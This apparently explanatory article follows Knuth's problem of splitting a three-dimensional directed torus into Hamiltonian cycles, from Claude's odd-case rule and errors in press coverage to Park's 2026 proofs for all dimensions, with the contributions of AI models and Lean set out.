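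Claude is unlikely to have reproduced the answer from its training data. No earlier solution of Knuth's problem has been found, and Claude spent most of an hour on approaches that failed, which would have been unnecessary if it had memorised the rule. The suspicion was reasonable because even Knuth had overlooked a paper by Darijani and colleagues on a closely related question, but that paper is about paths rather than cycles.

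### Finding the rule and proving it

The timing suggests that finding the rule was the hard step. Knuth had worked on the problem for several weeks without finding a general construction. Once he had Claude's program, he wrote the proof in a few days at most, and Morrison had a computer-checked version online by 4 March.

Knuth's count of similar solutions suggests that the rule was hard to think of but not deep. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, argued that AI is changing how mathematics is done "even by solving easy problems". Knuth's problem is a good example, because an hour of varied experiments was enough to solve it, but a busy expert had not got round to trying the right one.

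Knuth's proof was a substantive contribution because it covers every odd m and shows why the rule needs m to be odd. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who told Knuth about Morrison's work, explained the value of such reasons to Fortune in July 2026. He knows without calculating that 131 times 137 is not four million, because the product of two odd numbers is odd. Similarly, a reader who has followed the proof for Claude's rule can predict that the rule will fail at m = 1,000,000 without running the program.

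AI Beat went further than the commenters and wrote that Claude "did not — and could not — produce a proof". The first half is correct. The second does not follow from the session, because Stappers had asked Claude for a decomposition, and Knuth mentions no request to prove that the rule works. Nor was proof beyond language models in general. By 6 March, Exocija had obtained a proof for a simpler odd rule with the help of two models, and GPT-5.4 Pro had proved the first rule for even m. For that rule, models did both of the jobs that people had been arguing about:

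| | Odd m | Even m ≥ 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the rule | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Tested it for many values of m | Stappers | Ho |
| Proved it | Knuth | GPT-5.4 Pro |

The critics were therefore right about who proved the odd case, but the division of labour they pointed to lasted about a week. Knuth's phrase "automatic deduction" describes GPT-5.4 Pro's paper well, but it overstated what Claude's session achieved, since the session tested the rule but did not prove it.

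Even that paper depended partly on people. Ho chose the task, supplied a program that had passed extensive tests, and linked to Knuth's note, which contains the division into layers and a complete proof for odd m. GPT-5.4 Pro wrote the new proof, but it already had an example of how such a proof might go.

### Errors in the coverage

The most conspicuous error is the problem's age in the headline of logdew's *Claude Opus 4.6 Solved a 30-Year Problem* (2026), which cites a Substack post with the same claim in its title. Knuth wrote that he had worked on the problem for several weeks, and the logdew article uses "decades" in one paragraph and "weeks" in another. Some of the related mathematics is decades old, including the 1982 proof that m = 2 is impossible, but Knuth's question came up while he was drafting a section of his current volume.

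The same article credits Claude with recognising its serpentine as the modular Gray code, but Knuth made that observation while correcting Claude's formula. The article also calls the unsolved cases "even dimensions", although the digraph always has three dimensions and "even" describes m, the length of each side.

Several accounts omit that Claude's solution covers only odd m. The Engineer's Codex article *Claude Just Solved an Open Math Problem That Had Stumped Researchers* correctly reports that Knuth had worked on the problem for several weeks, but its summary credits Claude with a general decomposition. Virtual Uncle gave Knuth's age as 94, when he was 88.

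*The Economist* also covered the episode. DOsinga, in *The world this wiki*, had a language model summarise a year of the magazine, and the entry on Knuth contains mistakes that may come from the summary rather than the magazine. It says that Claude solved the cases where "an odd number of routes remained" at each stop, but three arcs leave every vertex whether m is odd or even. It also says that a researcher used GPT-5.4 Pro to solve the even case a few weeks later, but GPT-5.4 Pro proved a rule that another model had found, and did so within about a week.

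Stappers found solutions for values of m up to 16. He needed only one for each m, and no number of such solutions proves the general theorem. The logdew article says that he "exhaustively verified" these cases, which wrongly suggests that he checked every possibility. That would be infeasible for m = 16, where there are 6⁴⁰⁹⁶ direction rules.

Later in the year, AI did solve problems that were decades old. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture (Howlett, *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, 2026), which says that if no single edge's removal would disconnect part of a graph, the graph has a collection of cycles that uses every edge exactly twice. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. On 21 November, the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker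 claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reported only a claim, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the same day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

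## From three dimensions to every dimension, April to September 2026

Knuth's problem has an obvious generalization to d coordinates. The vertices of D_d(m) are all lists of d numbers modulo m, each vertex has d arcs, and the task is to divide the arcs into d Hamiltonian cycles. Park published a proof of the general theorem on 17 September 2026:

**D_d(m) splits into d Hamiltonian cycles for every m ≥ 3 and every d ≥ 2.**

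Solutions in some dimensions follow from solutions in smaller ones. D_6(m), for example, is the product of two copies of D_3(m), and each copy splits into three Hamiltonian cycles of length m³, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Every arc of D_6(m) follows an arc of one of these cycles in one of the copies. The arcs that follow cycle 0 in either copy form a D_2(m³), which splits into two Hamiltonian cycles. The same is true for cycles 1 and 2, which makes six Hamiltonian cycles in all.

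The argument works for any d = ab if D_a(m) and D_b(mᵃ) have decompositions. The decompositions in two and three dimensions therefore gave decompositions in 4, 6, 8, 9 and every other dimension that is a product of twos and threes. Only prime d needed new constructions, starting with d = 5.

### Five and seven dimensions

In April, Park (2026) solved the case d = 5 for odd m in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 5-torus for odd modulus*. Each of the five cycles, or colours, bumps a fixed coordinate in every layer except layer 1. In that layer, we subtract 1 from the last coordinate so that all five add up to 0, and the coordinate each cycle bumps depends on which of the five are then 0.

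Five numbers that add up to 0 cannot include exactly four zeros, so there are 27 possible patterns of zeros. Park's table lists seven of them, and rotating the coordinates and colours together gives the other 20. Because of this symmetry, the five return maps are the same map in different coordinates, and Park has to follow only one.

That map acts on the m⁴ vertices of layer 0. As in the Route E proof, Park records only some of the vertices on the route and counts the returns between them. For m = 5, Park records 20 of the 625 vertices, in five rows of four. In each of the first four rows, the gaps to the next recorded vertex are 15, 30, 40 and 40 returns. In the last row, they are 113, 4, 4 and 4. Each row adds up to 125, so the total is 625. Since the recorded vertices form a single loop, the route covers the whole layer. The formulas start at m = 5, and for m = 3 Park prints all 81 vertices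 of the layer in order.

In seven dimensions, where layer 0 has m⁶ vertices, Park (2026) changed the method. *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 7-torus at odd modulus via root-flat certificates* avoids following the route when m is odd and at least 7. In each layer, each of the seven colours gets a different symbol from 0, Δ, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A colour with the symbol 0 bumps the last coordinate. For the other symbols, the coordinate bumped depends on which running sum of the vertex's coordinates is the first to equal 0.

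With this design, whether a colour is Hamiltonian depends only on how many times it receives each symbol, not on the order. The colour is Hamiltonian if its count for 0 is a unit modulo m and its counts for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 each differ from its count for Δ by a unit. For m = 7, one of the colours receives 0 once, Δ twice and 6 four times. The differences are −2, −2, −2, −2 and 2, all units modulo 7. Park therefore needs only a 7 × 7 table of suitable counts in which every row and column adds up to m. A theorem of Dénes Kőnig turns such a table into a schedule of m layers.

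The method cannot work for m = 3 or m = 5. Every colour needs the symbol 0 at least once, and each layer gives it to only one colour, so seven colours need at least seven layers. For these two values, Park found direction rules by computer search and checked them in Lean. For m = 5, that meant following each of the seven cycles through the 15,625 vertices of layer 0.

Park expected the next prime, 11, to be much harder for these methods, because the tables would be far larger and following the route would need nested records. But by 10 May a proof covered odd m in every dimension. It used separate constructions for dimensions 2, 3, 5 and 7, the argument for products, and a rule that leads from dimension b to dimension 2b+1. The rule gives dimension 11 from dimension 5, and every larger prime is also 2b+1 for some smaller b, so no further special cases were needed.

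A month later, Park's (2026) *Short Second Proof of the Odd-Modulus Directed Torus Hamilton Decomposition Theorem* replaced all of this with a single operation that adds one coordinate at a time.

### Coordinate splitting

The method starts from a cycle of m vertices, with d parallel copies of every arc. If each colour takes its own copy, all d colours are Hamiltonian cycles. This digraph has only one coordinate, x, and every colour bumps it at every step.

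A split replaces a coordinate with two new ones that add up to it. At every vertex, we select some of the colours that used to bump the old coordinate. These now bump the second new coordinate, t, and the rest bump the first. Either way the sum goes up by 1, so each colour follows its old route while t counts how often we have selected it.

The total-shift test applies here. A colour's total is the number of vertices at which we select it. If the colour was a single cycle before the split, it remains a single cycle exactly when its total is a unit modulo m.

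Each split divides a bundle of parallel arcs as evenly as possible. For d = 5, the bundle sizes go from 5 to 3+2, then to 2+1+2, 1+1+1+2 and 1+1+1+1+1. After d−1 splits, no parallel arcs remain, and the digraph is D_d(m).

For d = 3, two splits are enough. Call the colours p, q and r. The first split replaces x by y and k, with y + k = x. We select p at x = 0, q at x = 1, and r at every other x. The selected colour bumps k and the other two bump y. The totals are 1 for p, 1 for q and m−2 for r, which are all units when m is odd. For m = 3, colour p visits the pairs (x, k) in the order

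00, 11, 21, 01, 12, 22, 02, 10, 20,

and then returns to 00.

The second split replaces y by i and j. At each of the m² vertices, two colours bump y. We select one of them to bump i, and the other bumps j.

| x | Colours that bump y | Selected if k = 0 | Selected if k ≠ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | q and r | q | r |
| 1 | p and r | p | r |
| any other | p and q | q | q |

Colour p has total 1, colour q has total 1 + m(m−2) ≡ 1 (mod m), and colour r has total 2(m−1) ≡ −2 (mod m). For odd m these totals are units modulo m, so all three colours are Hamiltonian cycles of D_3(m).

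The old coordinate x is now the layer number i+j+k, so the table gives a direction rule. In layer 0 with k = 0, for example, q bumps i, p bumps k and r bumps j. If we number q, p and r as cycles 0, 1 and 2, this is the permutation 021. The other cases also agree with Park's March rule for odd m, so two splits give the same rule as the earlier Kempe swaps.

For even m, the first split already fails. With m = 4, r has total 2 and breaks into two loops:

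00, 10, 20, 31, 02, 12, 22, 33, and

01, 11, 21, 32, 03, 13, 23, 30.

A different selection would not help when m is even. We select one colour at each of the m vertices, so the three totals add up to m. Each total would have to be a unit modulo m, and therefore odd, but three odd numbers cannot have an even sum.

### Why a suitable selection always exists for odd m

With more colours, later splits involve many vertices at which different groups of colours bump the coordinate being split. The construction stays manageable because a split creates a block of m new vertices for each old one, and a colour's direction is the same at every vertex in the block. In the second split above, the m vertices with the same x form a block.

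**For odd m, if every block has at least two colours that bump the coordinate being split, and every colour does so in some block, we can select half of those colours at each vertex, rounding down, so that every total is a unit modulo m.**

Every colour meets the second condition because a Hamiltonian cycle has to change every coordinate.

Park gives a version in which every total is 1, −1, 2 or −2 modulo m. It needs at most three different selections in a block: one for the first vertex, one for the second, and one for all the others. For two colours, selecting one colour at the first vertex and the other everywhere else contributes 1 and −1. For three colours, the selection in the first split above contributes 1, 1 and −2. Any larger group of colours divides into pairs and at most one group of three, so these two cases are enough for a single block.

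When several blocks share colours, the contributions to a colour can cancel. Park therefore links the blocks and colours in a tree and works outwards from one colour. Wherever a block connects a colour to just one new colour, it can move part of the first colour's total to the second. This always works because each of the four allowed numbers is a sum of two allowed numbers, one to move and one to leave behind. For example, 1 = 2 + (−1) and 2 = 1 + 1.

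The idea of splitting came from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which Park had asked for a shorter proof based on adding a coordinate. The model also proposed a selection theorem that was too general because it did not require blocks. In a counterexample with m = 3, each of three vertices offers two parallel choices, but all of them add to the same total, so picking one per vertex always gives 3, which is 0 modulo 3. The counterexample led to the version with blocks, where each vertex offers a choice between different colours.

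### Even m in even dimensions

The selection theorem does not hold for even m, for the reason that the first split showed. Each loop of a colour must have its own total, which must be a unit and therefore odd. But each block contributes the same number of selections at each of its m vertices, so its contribution is even. A group of colours that shares no block with the others must therefore contain an even number of loops, counted across all its colours. Park proves that this condition is also sufficient, and that all the totals can then be 1 or −1.

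When d is even, the starting cycle has one block with d colours, so the first split is possible. But a careless selection can make the next split impossible. Suppose d = 6, with the colours numbered 1 to 6, and we select 2, 4 and 6 at x = 0 and 1, 3 and 5 everywhere else. All the totals are 1 or m−1, so the first split succeeds. Colours 2, 4 and 6 now bump the new coordinate only in the block over x = 0, where no other colour bumps it. When we split that coordinate, the totals for these three colours must be odd and add up to m, which is impossible.

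Park's method spreads the exceptions over two vertices:

| x | Selected colours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 3, 6 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 5 |
| any other | 1, 3, 5 |

The totals are again 1 or m−1, but now the first two rows each share a colour with the third, so all six colours are linked. The selections' complements, which bump the other new coordinate, are linked too. Park proves that one can always select in this way, so the parity condition still holds after every split, which settles the problem for all even d.

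### A spare loop for odd d

When m is even and d is odd, the starting block has an odd number of colours, so no first split can keep them all Hamiltonian. Park avoids this problem by letting one colour consist of two loops until the last step, which makes the total number of loops d+1, an even number.

The failed split for d = 3 provides such a colour. For even m, it leaves p and q with one loop each and r with two. These four loops satisfy the parity condition, and a suitable second split turns them into four loops of D_3(m). Colours p and q are then Hamiltonian, and r consists of two loops with m³/2 vertices each.

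For d = 7, Park adds four more colours on the same three coordinates, using parallel arcs. All four are Hamiltonian, so there are eight loops in total. Four more splits give D_7(m) and keep the eight loops intact. Park removes the extra loop only after these splits, by changing the directions of p, q and r at certain vertices. Removing it earlier would leave an odd number of loops and make the next split impossible.

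The changes come from three dimensions, where one can replace the rule for p, q and r with a true decomposition of D_3(m). In the larger digraph, Park makes the same changes on a single copy of D_3(m), at vertices where the coordinates added by the later splits are 0. But the effect of these changes on the number of loops depends on the order in which each loop visits the changed vertices, and a split can alter that order.

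For example, take a loop of 12 vertices, numbered 0 to 11, that we want to change at 0, 4 and 8, and let m = 4. If we select the loop's colour at 1, 5, 9, 10 and 11, the total is 5, a unit modulo 4, so the split gives a single loop of 48 vertices. But this loop visits the copies of 0, 4 and 8 with t = 0 in the order 0, 8, 4. If we select the colour only at 9, the total is 1 and the new loop visits these copies after 0, 4 and 8 steps, as in the original loop. It then takes another 40 steps to return to the copy of 0 with t = 0.

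Park keeps the order by placing all the selections for each loop of p, q and r in one gap between changed vertices. After the split, that gap contains all the loop's new vertices with t ≠ 0, which leaves room for the selections in the next split. The first of these splits requires the replacement to agree with the original rule at four particular vertices, one on each of the four loops.

For this purpose, Park designed the September decomposition of D_3(m) for even m ≥ 4. In one layer, the permutation varies along three lines through a point. Each of the other layers uses 012, 120 or 201 throughout. Up to a shift, the three cycles are rotated copies of one another, the symmetry Claude tried to achieve in exploration 27.

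The final step changes m³ − m² − 4m + 7 vertices, however large d is. In D_7(4), it changes 39 of the 16,384 vertices. Before this step, six colours are Hamiltonian and the seventh consists of two loops of 8,192 vertices each. Afterwards, all seven are Hamiltonian.

Five dimensions need a separate construction because the method starts at d = 7. The extra colours must be even in number and supply at least one arc in each of three directions, so there must be at least four. For d = 5 and even m ≥ 6, Park begins with constant directions in each layer and makes five changes that join loops. Two colours are then Hamiltonian, and the return map of each of the other three has m loops. A last change on a plane of m² vertices joins these loops. For m = 4, the same changes work with a different starting table.

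### What Lean checks, and what the models did

Lean has checked the full theorem for all m ≥ 3 and d ≥ 2. According to Park, the proof depends on Lean's three standard axioms and 106 additional ones, each from a finite computation. For these computations, Lean compiles and runs a program and accepts its answer without checking the calculation in its kernel, so a reader must also trust the compiler.

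Of the 106 steps, 88 come from an earlier proof for odd m. The other 18 are for even m. Four of them check a decomposition of D_5(4), and 14 check return maps for Route E at m = 6 and m = 8. The general arguments for even m in even dimensions, and in odd dimensions from 7 up, use only the standard axioms. These 18 steps add little risk because they concern particular small digraphs, such as D_5(4) with 1,024 vertices, that anyone can check with another program.

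The Lean proof differs from the written one in places. It uses Route E for d = 3 and a different decomposition for D_5(4). It also omits the September paper's short selection argument for odd m, although a separate Lean proof covers the June version. The theorem has therefore been checked more thoroughly than some of the paper's arguments.

Park's papers also record a growing role for AI. For the five-dimensional proof, Park credits GPT-5.5 Pro with helping to design the table and follow the route, GPT-5.5 Codex with drafting the Lean code, and Claude Opus 4.7 with improving the writing. By June, a model had proposed the main idea of a proof. In September, Park wrote that generative AI had "contributed extensively to the construction of proofs", as well as to the calculations, the Lean code and the text. For the even case, Park used GPT-6 Pro, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

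Park chose the research direction and the proof strategy, reviewed the mathematics, and takes sole responsibility for the results. The disclosure in the September paper does not specify which model found which argument, so it is less detailed than Knuth's account of Claude's 31 explorations.

### Products of other digraphs

The theorem applies to many digraphs besides D_d(m). Its main consequence is:

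**If d digraphs each have n ≥ 3 vertices and each split into r Hamiltonian cycles, their product splits into dr Hamiltonian cycles.**

The proof is the same as the one that gave six dimensions from three. We number the cycles in each digraph from 1 to r and group the arcs of the product by cycle number. Each group is a copy of D_d(n), which splits into d Hamiltonian cycles. For example, if two ten-vertex digraphs each split into three Hamiltonian cycles, their product has 100 vertices and splits into six. The digraphs need the same number of vertices, since C_3 × C_4 has no Hamiltonian cycle, but they can otherwise be quite different.

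A decomposition also guarantees that D_d(m) still has a Hamiltonian cycle after losing any d−1 arcs, because each arc lies in only one of the d disjoint cycles. Losing d arcs can destroy every Hamiltonian cycle, as happens when they are all the arcs out of one vertex. Knuth's original digraph, where d = 3, therefore still has a Hamiltonian cycle after losing any two arcs, but may have none after losing three.

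Cutting each Hamiltonian cycle just before the same vertex gives d arc-disjoint Hamiltonian paths that start there. No more than d are possible, because d+1 would need more arcs than D_d(m) has. This answers a question of Darijani and colleagues about how many arc-disjoint Hamiltonian paths a product of directed cycles can contain, in the case where the directed cycles have equal length.

### Questions Park leaves open

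The theorem requires all the factors in the product to be directed cycles of the same length. A similar theorem for unequal lengths would need exceptions, because C_3 × C_6 has a Hamiltonian cycle but no decomposition into Hamiltonian cycles. Keating's condition settles the case of two factors, and Park asks which larger families a splitting method could handle.

Another way to lengthen D_d(m) is to insert m extra layers in which each colour always bumps its own fixed coordinate. After these m steps every colour returns to the same place within the layer, so the return maps do not change and all the colours stay Hamiltonian. Repeating this gives a digraph with any multiple of m layers. But this digraph is not a product of cycles of unequal lengths, because every closed route must pass through all the layers.

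Each arc of D_d(m) adds 1 to one coordinate, but a similar digraph can use other fixed steps. If d steps form a basis, meaning that every vertex is a unique combination of them modulo m, a change of coordinates turns their digraph into D_d(m). The theorem therefore also covers any set of steps that can be divided into bases. When m is a prime power, Park gives an exact test for whether such a division exists.

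For other m, a set of steps can pass the test for every prime factor and still have no such division. Park's example uses four steps modulo 30:

(1, 0), (15, 16), (10, 21), (6, 25).

Modulo each of 2, 3 and 5, the four steps can be divided into two bases, but no single division works for all three primes. Modulo 30, no two of the steps form a basis, so the theorem does not apply to this digraph. The digraph could still have a decomposition of another kind.

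Park also asks whether the number of vertices changed in the last step for odd d could grow like m² instead of m³. For m = 100, that step changes 989,607 of the 1,000,000 vertices in one copy of D_3(100). A related aim is to find a common starting point for all odd d ≥ 5, so that five dimensions would no longer need a separate construction.

For very large m or d, it is also unclear how quickly one can compute the next vertex of a cycle. Claude's rule requires only a few comparisons. For even m and odd d ≥ 7, Park shows that at most 4m² + 3d(d−4) different patterns of directions occur after the first split, before the final change, which gives at most 127 for D_7(4). But following a cycle also requires determining which pattern applies at each vertex, and Park leaves open how much computation this takes.
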